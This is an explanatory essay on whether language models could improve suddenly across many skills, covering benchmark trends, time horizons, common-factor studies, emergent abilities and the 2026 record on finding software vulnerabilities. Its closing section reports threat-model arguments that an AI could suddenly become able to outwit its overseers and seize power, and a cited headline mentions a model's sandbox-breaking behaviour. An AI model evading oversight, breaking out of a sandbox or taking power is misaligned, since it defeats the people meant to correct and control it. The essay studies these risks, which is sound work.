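# Could language models improve suddenly across many skills at once? The arguments, and the record on finding software vulnerabilities

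## What would count as a sudden, broad jump, and how would it be measured?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write prose, answer questions, solve mathematical problems and produce software. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, release new ones every few months. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and each new one is usually somewhat better than the one before. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that pattern. A single release might greatly improve many skills at once, or progress might stay gradual, or be fast in some skills and slow in others. Banks, hospitals and regulators have some time to prepare for the next model when progress is steady, but they would have very little if many skills improved suddenly.

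The search for flaws in software is the best-documented recent case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and described its cyber skills as a leap. The research group Epoch AI set out to check that claim in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Outsiders had more evidence than they do for most such announcements. The people who maintain a program can confirm whether a reported flaw exists, and a public catalogue keeps dated entries for the flaws they disclose. Several groups had also run the same cyber tests on successive models. But the case covers only one skill, with unusually clear right answers, so even an undisputed jump there wouldn't show whether other skills had improved too.

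### Level, slope, threshold and breadth

People who say that AI has "jumped" may mean different things. Suppose an index of model ability has risen by 15 points a year for several years, so that scores plotted against release dates form a nearly straight line.

- A change of level: one model lands well above the line, and progress then continues at 15 points a year from the new, higher position.
- A change of slope: the line itself steepens, say to 30 points a year, and no single model need stand out.
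- A threshold crossing: the line does not change at all, but ability passes the point at which a model becomes useful for some purpose.

Threshold crossings are the kind of change most easily mistaken for a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a program reports flaws in code, and its precision is the share of those reports that are real. The volunteers who maintain the code will soon stop reading the reports if only one in twenty is real, but they will read them all if one in two is. Even if precision rose steadily between those levels, the improvement will look sudden to the volunteers.

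A one-off jump in level is hard to tell apart from a steeper slope when it first appears. If the slope in the invented example doubles, the newest model eight months later is 10 points above the old line, just as it would be after a one-off jump of 10 points. Only later releases can show which change occurred. After another year, models would still be 10 points above the old line if there had been a one-off jump, but 25 points above it if the slope had doubled. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, where two new models beat its earlier trend and it could not yet say whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. The two changes can also happen together, and one of the fits in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for that.

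Breadth is the number of unrelated skills that change at about the same time, whereas level, slope and threshold describe how a single measure changes. In a broad jump, many unrelated skills improve well beyond their earlier trends at once. A gain in both programming and finding flaws in programs is weak evidence of breadth because the two skills overlap so much.

A November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes uneven progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical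 arguments.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models, usually by the percentage they answer correctly. It distinguishes models well only within a limited range of ability. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for a mathematics competition. A much better successor could gain at most 8 points on the word problems, and a far weaker model would score about the same as GPT-4 on the competition paper.

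A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the highest achievable score that it no longer separates strong models. According to Epoch AI, this usually takes one to three years. Saturation can happen well below 100%, because some questions contain errors that would cause even a perfect model to be marked wrong. It can hide a jump, because a model far better than the others would get nearly the same score.

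METR's answer was to measure models in units of human working time. Its time horizon is the length of task, by the clock of a human expert, that a model completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled people attempt each task and METR averages the times of those who succeed, falling back on estimates where it has no reliable timings. The model then attempts the same tasks as an agent, meaning that it plans and takes actions with tools over many steps. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In its original form the curve is

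log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the price of each doubling in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). An 80% horizon is shorter, because it asks for more reliability.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a task takes a person; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are nearly all software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check, so a long time horizon is little evidence of broad ability.

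Because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially, METR summarises the trend as a doubling time. That figure depends on the choice of tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), revising the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Errors in the human timings seem to matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied those timings in several ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

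Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model whose time horizon rises quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range will appear to have improved more than it has.

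Measurement is most difficult at the top of the range, where any jump in 2026 would appear. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, The Decoder reported that METR's estimate was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55; only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The second interval lies wholly inside the first, so these estimates can't show whether Mythos Preview was a large advance on Opus 4.6, a small one or none. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the problem remains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say in the rest of the title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

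### Putting many tests on one scale

Another way round saturation is to combine benchmarks of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. In its two-parameter form the model is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the ability of the AI model, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates models. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Epoch AI applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so that P becomes the expected score, and estimates all the values of θ, b and a together. It can do this because many of the same models have been tested on different benchmarks. If nearly all the models tested on two benchmarks do worse on one of them, that one is harder, and Epoch AI can then place a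 model tested only on the harder one on the same scale as the rest.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, but with different slopes (a). A rise in ability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (a = 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (a = 0.21). The formula gives a much smaller gain near saturation, with the expected ARC-AGI score rising only from about 96% to 99% between abilities of 160 and 170.

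The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI says that when the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the shape of the curve in the formula, and nobody can check it directly.

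Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, tested whether such an index can reveal a change of slope. They used artificial data in which they knew the answer, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimated abilities. When progress doubled in speed for all models, they could detect the change within two to three months at moderate noise. But when nothing had changed, the procedure still produced a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so a bend in the line is little more than a reason to look for other evidence.

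The index also compresses every skill into one number, a simplification that Ho and colleagues acknowledge. A jump confined to one field would move it only a little, and a high overall score does not show that every skill has improved. The domain-specific versions of the ECI (mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity) are more useful for measuring breadth, because they show whether a model is above trend in each domain. But these three domains are all technical and cover only a small part of what people use these models for.

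### Months ahead of trend

Index points are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into time. A model's lead over the trend is its gap above the trend line divided by the line's slope. If an index rises 15 points a year and a new model scores 10 points above the line on its release date, the lead is 10/15 of a year, or 8 months, so the earlier trend would have reached that score 8 months later. For time horizons, the calculation uses doublings. If the horizon doubles every 4 months and a model reaches four times the expected length, it is two doublings, or 8 months, ahead.

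The estimated lead depends on the slope of the line. If the true slope in the example were 20 points a year, the same model would be 6 months ahead instead of 8. The analyst has to fit the line to earlier models only, because including the jump would pull the line up and make the jump look smaller. The scatter of earlier models also matters. A score ten points above the line is remarkable if earlier models usually fall within three points of it, but not if they often miss by eight. Estimates of a lead therefore need uncertainty intervals. Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview's lead on its cyber index at 7 months, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13.

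### The vocabulary of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program do what it should not allow. It is like a fault in an electronic lock, sold to thousands of hotels, that under certain conditions lets in a guest whose stay has ended. While the maker is unaware of the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. An exploit is a worked-out way of using the flaw, like a method for using the lock's fault to get into a room. Once a vulnerability is public, it can get a numbered entry, called a CVE record, in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that anyone can consult.

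Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which means finding a flaw without being told where to look, from exploit development, which means working out how to use a known flaw in an attack. Most of the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks it had gathered by June 2026 tested exploit development, and it knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Evidence about discovery therefore relies largely on counts of flaws found in real software. Those counts lag behind the discoveries because public records take time to appear, and they also rise when people simply search harder.

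### The releases

These are the main releases in the 2026 record.

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| Second half of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI |
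| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind |

The November entries are based on Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and two 2026 notes by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*.

Testers worked with two versions of Mythos Preview. One was an early internal checkpoint, a snapshot from before the model's release, and the other was the stronger version that Anthropic gave on 7 April to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the early version scored very close to GPT-5.5 and the April version scored well above it, so some of the public argument about whether Mythos was a jump came from people discussing different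 models under the same name.

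## Do language models' skills improve together?

Language models are likely to improve suddenly across many skills only if those skills tend to improve together. If programming, chemistry and legal drafting each improved for separate reasons, a new model would rarely be above trend in all three. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on quite different mental tests were correlated, and attributed this to a single "general intelligence". Researchers now apply the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

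### Extracting a common factor

The data form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Analysts first rescale every column to the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counts for more because its scores vary more. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first component. If its weights are all positive and about equal, it's close to a plain average and serves as the common factor. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation.

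The share of variation that the first component explains depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair among K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the share would be

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores on twelve benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variation in scores. That is close to the 81% expected if every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the first component would explain only 1/12 of the variation, or 8%.

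An earlier paper, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), found a similar result in 77 open models. One component explained nearly 80% of the variation in test scores, and three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflected programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues used this shared structure to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, based on simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5.

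Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied the method to a wider set of tests, the ones behind its combined index (the ECI), and the first component explained only about half of the variation. The lower share is unsurprising, because the tests ranged from graduate-level science questions to video games and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. If skills improved separately, the gap between these correlations should be much larger.

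A language model's general score is a good but imperfect guide to skills the score does not measure. Zhu held back four benchmarks of professional or tool-using work one at a time and predicted each from the other eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor description raised that to 81%. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) tested something closer to a buyer's problem, predicting which of two recent systems will do better on a given benchmark. Scores on other benchmarks gave the right order for 83% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

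### Why a common factor need not be a common cause

Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, even though growing taller doesn't teach children words. Language models' scores on two tests can likewise be correlated because newer models do better on both. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart would come out in the same order on almost any test.

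Later models are usually larger than earlier ones and have learned from more data, and their developers have trained them on more kinds of task. Any of these differences could raise many scores together. Training on more kinds of task could do so even if practice at one task didn't help with another.

Three analyses have tried to remove part of this effect.

- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, subtracted the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71.
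- Zhu made a similar adjustment, using factor analysis, which looks only at the variation that benchmarks share. The first factor's portion fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop.
- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for the number of parameters instead of the date. The average correlation among 19 reasoning and language tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

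These adjusted figures matter more here than the raw ones because a capability jump is a departure from trend. They show that a model that does better in one skill than its release date would suggest generally does better in others too. But a good part of that pattern comes from comparing strong models with weak ones released at about the same time. Llama 2 70B Chat, for instance, came out four months after GPT-4, had the lowest general score of Krakauer's 19 models, and was behind on nearly everything. This kind of lag is poor evidence that the next frontier model will jump ahead across the board.

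The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of scale and benchmarks. Kearns found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation in the raw scores. After a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, whether or not the analysis included model size. The same kind of transformation raised the first factor's share in Zhu's data to about 92%. The most precise claim these results safely support is probably that most of the variation is shared.

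Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor, and the benchmark table would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work to improve, but developers work on them all because customers want them all.

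One small piece of evidence favours the contingent world. The second component in Epoch AI's data contrasts models good at working as agents with models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models at the agent end were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. But the component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence. A benchmark of some unusual skill that no developer had trained for would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

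### How uneven are the models?

Language models' skills can share a strong common factor even if each model is much better at some skills than at others. Suppose every model is far better at mathematics than at visual puzzles, and each new one improves at both. The two skills could still be perfectly correlated across models, because correlation measures whether models that are better at one skill also tend to be better at the other.

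Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, define it relative to people. For each task i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result cannot outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of z across tasks. J is 0 for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task.

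The worked example uses two tasks. On a 15-question mathematics competition paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 and the human contestants averaged 6.24, giving the model a z-score of 1.99. On visual puzzles, it scored 41% and humans averaged 64.2%, giving it a z-score of −1.02. The two z-scores give it an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, which give it an index of 0.91.

So the newer model looks less jagged, mainly because it improved so much on the puzzles. But a perfect 15 on the competition paper would give z = 2.50, so even a huge advance in mathematics would barely have raised its score. Morris and colleagues offer the figures as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are too few to show whether models in general are becoming less jagged.

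Krakauer looked for uneven development in the correlations between benchmark scores. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on. That was when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. The drop might mean that skills have started to improve more independently. The evidence is weak, because the later group contains only four models and because one of the benchmarks, the set of school-level word problems called GSM8K, was already close to saturation in 2023. Differences between scores on a saturated test are largely noise, so its correlation with other tests falls even if the underlying skills still improve together.

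Krakauer also removed the common factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. The procedure nearly guarantees this, because with five benchmarks of about equal weight, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and he found −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53), so skills seem to move in clusters as well as all together.

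### Levels and growth rates across domains

METR's time horizons compare models' skills by how long tasks take people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from published scores on existing benchmarks, in some cases with only rough estimates of those task times.

| Domain | 50% time horizon by mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
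| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable, as it rests on different data | About 20 months |

Time horizons differed far more between skills than most of their growth rates did. A model that could handle a 100-minute programming task could manage only a minute or two of routine work in a browser or a desktop program, yet both horizons were doubling at similar speeds. At one doubling every four months, a horizon takes almost two years to grow 50-fold, which matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Self-driving improved much more slowly. Its horizon doubled every 20 months, or grew about 1.5-fold a year, while METR found that the horizon for contest mathematics doubled every three months, or grew 16-fold a year.

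METR saw no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. But its list of domains is short and leaves out most of what managers and nurses do, and people tend to build benchmarks for skills where they expect progress. The low figure for computer use may also be partly due to clumsy tools. On one of the two benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures that its creators examined. The method did not work for videos, because long videos were hardly more difficult for models than short ones.

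These figures describe models from early and mid-2025, and the horizons are now well out of date. METR has since updated its software trend but still refers readers to the 2025 comparison for other domains. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate within METR's range for software and science.

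The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) also shows skills improving together over two years but reaching different levels. Models had overtaken PhD-level experts on its open-ended chemistry and biology questions. In cybersecurity, they had gone from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to their first expert-level ones in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

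The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 60,000 ratings of answers by 41 models to ordinary office tasks from nearly the whole range of US occupations. Raters with experience of the work judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The paper distinguishes "crashing waves", which are abrupt gains on a narrow set of tasks, from "rising tides", which are continuous gains on a wide set, and it found rising tides. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from 60% to 70% between spring 2024 and summer 2025, and newer models gained by similar amounts in most job families. Success rates differed less between job families than in METR's comparison, ranging from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair.

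This is good evidence that skills improve together, though the study's design removed much of the unevenness it could have found. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-4 had judged a language model could speed up. They put all the necessary information in the prompt and asked for at most 700 words. No task required a model to operate software or deal with other people over several days, and METR's comparison and everyday experience suggest that models would score lowest on such tasks. The models also made no broad jump during the period studied, so the study can't show what one would look like.

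### What each pattern predicts

The correlation between departures from trend determines how far above trend a model should be in one skill if it is above trend in another. If the correlation is 0.71, as in Krakauer's adjusted data, a model two standard deviations above trend in programming should on average be 1.4 above trend in another skill. If it is 0.2, the model should on average be only 0.4 above. A strong common factor therefore makes broad jumps possible, but it doesn't make a jump more likely to happen. Nobody has a good estimate of this correlation for frontier models alone.

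The two explanations for the common factor also imply different kinds of jumps. In Epoch AI's deep world, a single improvement in training could raise skills that the developer had never worked on. In the contingent world, a broad jump would require many separate efforts to produce large gains in the same release. That could happen at a company with enough money, but narrow jumps in skills that a developer had recently concentrated on should be much more common. These would barely change a general index, and Morris and colleagues warn that anyone who tracks only general ability may be surprised by them. One of their examples is a sudden gain in finding software vulnerabilities.

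Because language models are much better at some skills than others, those skills would become useful at different times, perhaps years apart, even if they all improved at the same rate. A jump equal to eight months of progress would make some skills newly useful and leave others well short of useful, so a broad jump in ability could look like several narrow ones to the people affected.

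## Can gradual improvement produce abrupt new abilities?

A language model can go from almost never finishing a job to usually finishing it, even if the underlying skill has improved steadily. This is most likely with long jobs, because a single mistake can spoil the result.

### A task with thirty steps

Suppose an agent is arranging a business trip that takes 30 steps, and one mistake, such as a mistyped date, ruins the booking. If p is the chance of getting any one step right, the chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. An agent that gets 90% of steps right will complete the booking only 4% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 21% of the time, and at 99%, 74% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer tasks.

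| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

Raising an agent's success rate on single steps from 90% to 99% looks like a modest improvement, but for a customer whose tasks take many steps, it can turn a nearly useless agent into a fairly dependable one.

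Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find the longest task, H, that a model completes with success rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that is 99% reliable per step can complete a 69-step task about 50% of the time. At 99.5%, it can complete a 138-step task at the same success rate. A gain of half a percentage point could look like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can handle.

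The rise is steep but not instantaneous. When errors are rare, the chance of success is about e^(−nε), where n is the number of steps and ε is the error rate per step. Success climbs from 10% to 90% as ε falls 22-fold, or about four and a half halvings, however many steps the task has. Each halving doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. If METR's doubling time of 131 days held for such tasks, the climb would take about 19 months, and developers would release several models along the way. For the whole change to happen in one release, the error rate would have to fall much faster than usual.

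### When the steps are not independent

The calculation makes three assumptions that don't hold for real agents: every step has the same chance of success, a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and the agent never corrects a mistake.

Fixing mistakes can matter as much as avoiding them. If the agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, its effective reliability on each step rises from p to p + c(1 − p). An agent that gets 90% of steps right and repairs nine in ten mistakes is effectively 99% reliable on each step, so it completes the 30-step booking 74% of the time instead of 4%. Better self-checking could therefore produce an abrupt gain with no improvement in first attempts. Self-checking also makes later gains more gradual. Raising first-attempt reliability from 90% to 95% increases this agent's completion rate from 74% to 86%, compared with an increase from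 4% to 21% for an agent that can't repair its mistakes.

Differences between tasks also make the rise more gradual. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on the simpler half of trips and gets 80% of steps right on the other half. Its average reliability is still 90%, but it completes about half of all bookings. METR's results for GPT-5, which always completed some tasks and never completed others, look more like this example than like the simple formula.

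Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, and this was also true of larger models.

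Adding written reasoning, a single change in how a model works, led to a very large gain on one task. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, couldn't manage even four additions in a single turn, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. The task is much simpler than most real work.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers had argued about abrupt gains for years before agents could do long tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, on a test of mostly three-digit addition and subtraction, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Google's LaMDA models showed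 a similar rise at 68 billion.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. The arithmetic is the same as in the 30-step task. An answer with several digits earns a point only if every digit is right, so accuracy on whole answers can rise sharply while accuracy on each digit improves smoothly.

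"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abrupt jumps can come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models' answers to four-digit addition problems. Marking each answer right or wrong gave an accuracy that stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the models got larger. Marking the same answers by how many tokens (short pieces of text) needed correcting gave a score that improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave all-or-nothing credit on multiple-choice questions.

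Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim real emergence was impossible, and they acknowledged that errors on successive tokens aren't independent. Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they had also seen abrupt gains on classification tasks, where the answer isn't a series of digits that must all be correct.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. This is hard to dispute from a user's point of view, since a payment with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account. The smoother score still helps forecasters because it shows progress while the all-or-nothing score is stuck at zero, but they also need a way to predict when the all-or-nothing score will rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine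 that the "mirage" paper had not provided one.

Some jumps also remain when performance is scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two large sets of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy and for two continuous scores, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A recent textbook treatment, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

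### Luck in training

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a newer explanation that fits neither side neatly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models generalising well and others failing almost completely. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

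Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. A company that trains one model of each size might well see the two smaller models fail and the two larger ones succeed, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. The jump between the second and third models would be real, but the size at which it occurred would be partly luck.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also found a real size threshold, below which no model succeeded. Some models succeeded just above it, but successful models became the majority only at considerably larger sizes.

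Evidence from actual language models is more limited. The same researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset some of its last layers in 80 different ways and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% and the other at least 25%. Random guessing scores 25%, so much of the difference between the groups was whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format.

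Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the cause of abrupt new abilities. They studied Pythia, a family of small models with snapshots saved throughout training, using ten training runs at each of five sizes. On a task that required repeating an earlier sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. The timing of this jump varied between runs, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

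The sudden rise coincided with a change in the models' attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model uses to predict the next word. Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns from 16 of the model's attention components into a snapshot of the model from just before the rise. That alone recovered most of the gain, so the patterns were probably what the model had been missing.

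The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and frontier models learned to repeat sequences long ago. Luck could plausibly still affect skills at the edge of what a frontier model can do. Outsiders can't check, because they would have to train the same frontier model many times.

### Gradual progress and sudden danger

Some people who fear that AI systems could take power from humans apply the threshold argument to danger. They reason that AI ability may rise smoothly, but the danger depends on whether an AI can outwit the people overseeing it, and that could change from "sometimes" to "reliably" in a short time. Several dangerous skills, such as persuasion and AI research, depend on general ability and may arrive close together. If one lags, the others will be stronger by the time it arrives. A small improvement could then give an AI the last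 skill it lacked, with little warning.

The length of the transition depends on the pace of progress as well as the shape of the curve. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 382 points below an opponent has an expected score of 10%, and a player rated 382 points above has an expected score of 90%. A program that gained 50 points a year would take about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% against the same opponent. At 500 points a year, it would take about 18 months. The threshold argument therefore holds only if the underlying ability is rising fast.

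In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the philosopher Will MacAskill writes that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely" and that he sees no good argument for expecting highly discontinuous progress. The review is quoted at length in a forum post, *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*. Critics have read MacAskill as holding that gradual progress makes sudden danger unlikely, but his claim is narrower. He adds that AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, argues that a century's worth of technological progress could happen in a decade.

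He went further in a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, where he expects "massive acceleration" and calls the risk of an AI takeover high, giving 1% to 40% as an example range. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress would happen in one year.

The threshold argument therefore doesn't refute MacAskill, since he accepts that gradual progress could be very fast. He and Bensinger disagree about the models that come just before the dangerous ones. MacAskill thinks people could study those models and use them to help make the next generation safe. Bensinger compares this view to that of a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day and assumes that slow growth rules out a coup. The general's behavior while he is too weak for a coup is a poor guide to what he'll do once he can win one.

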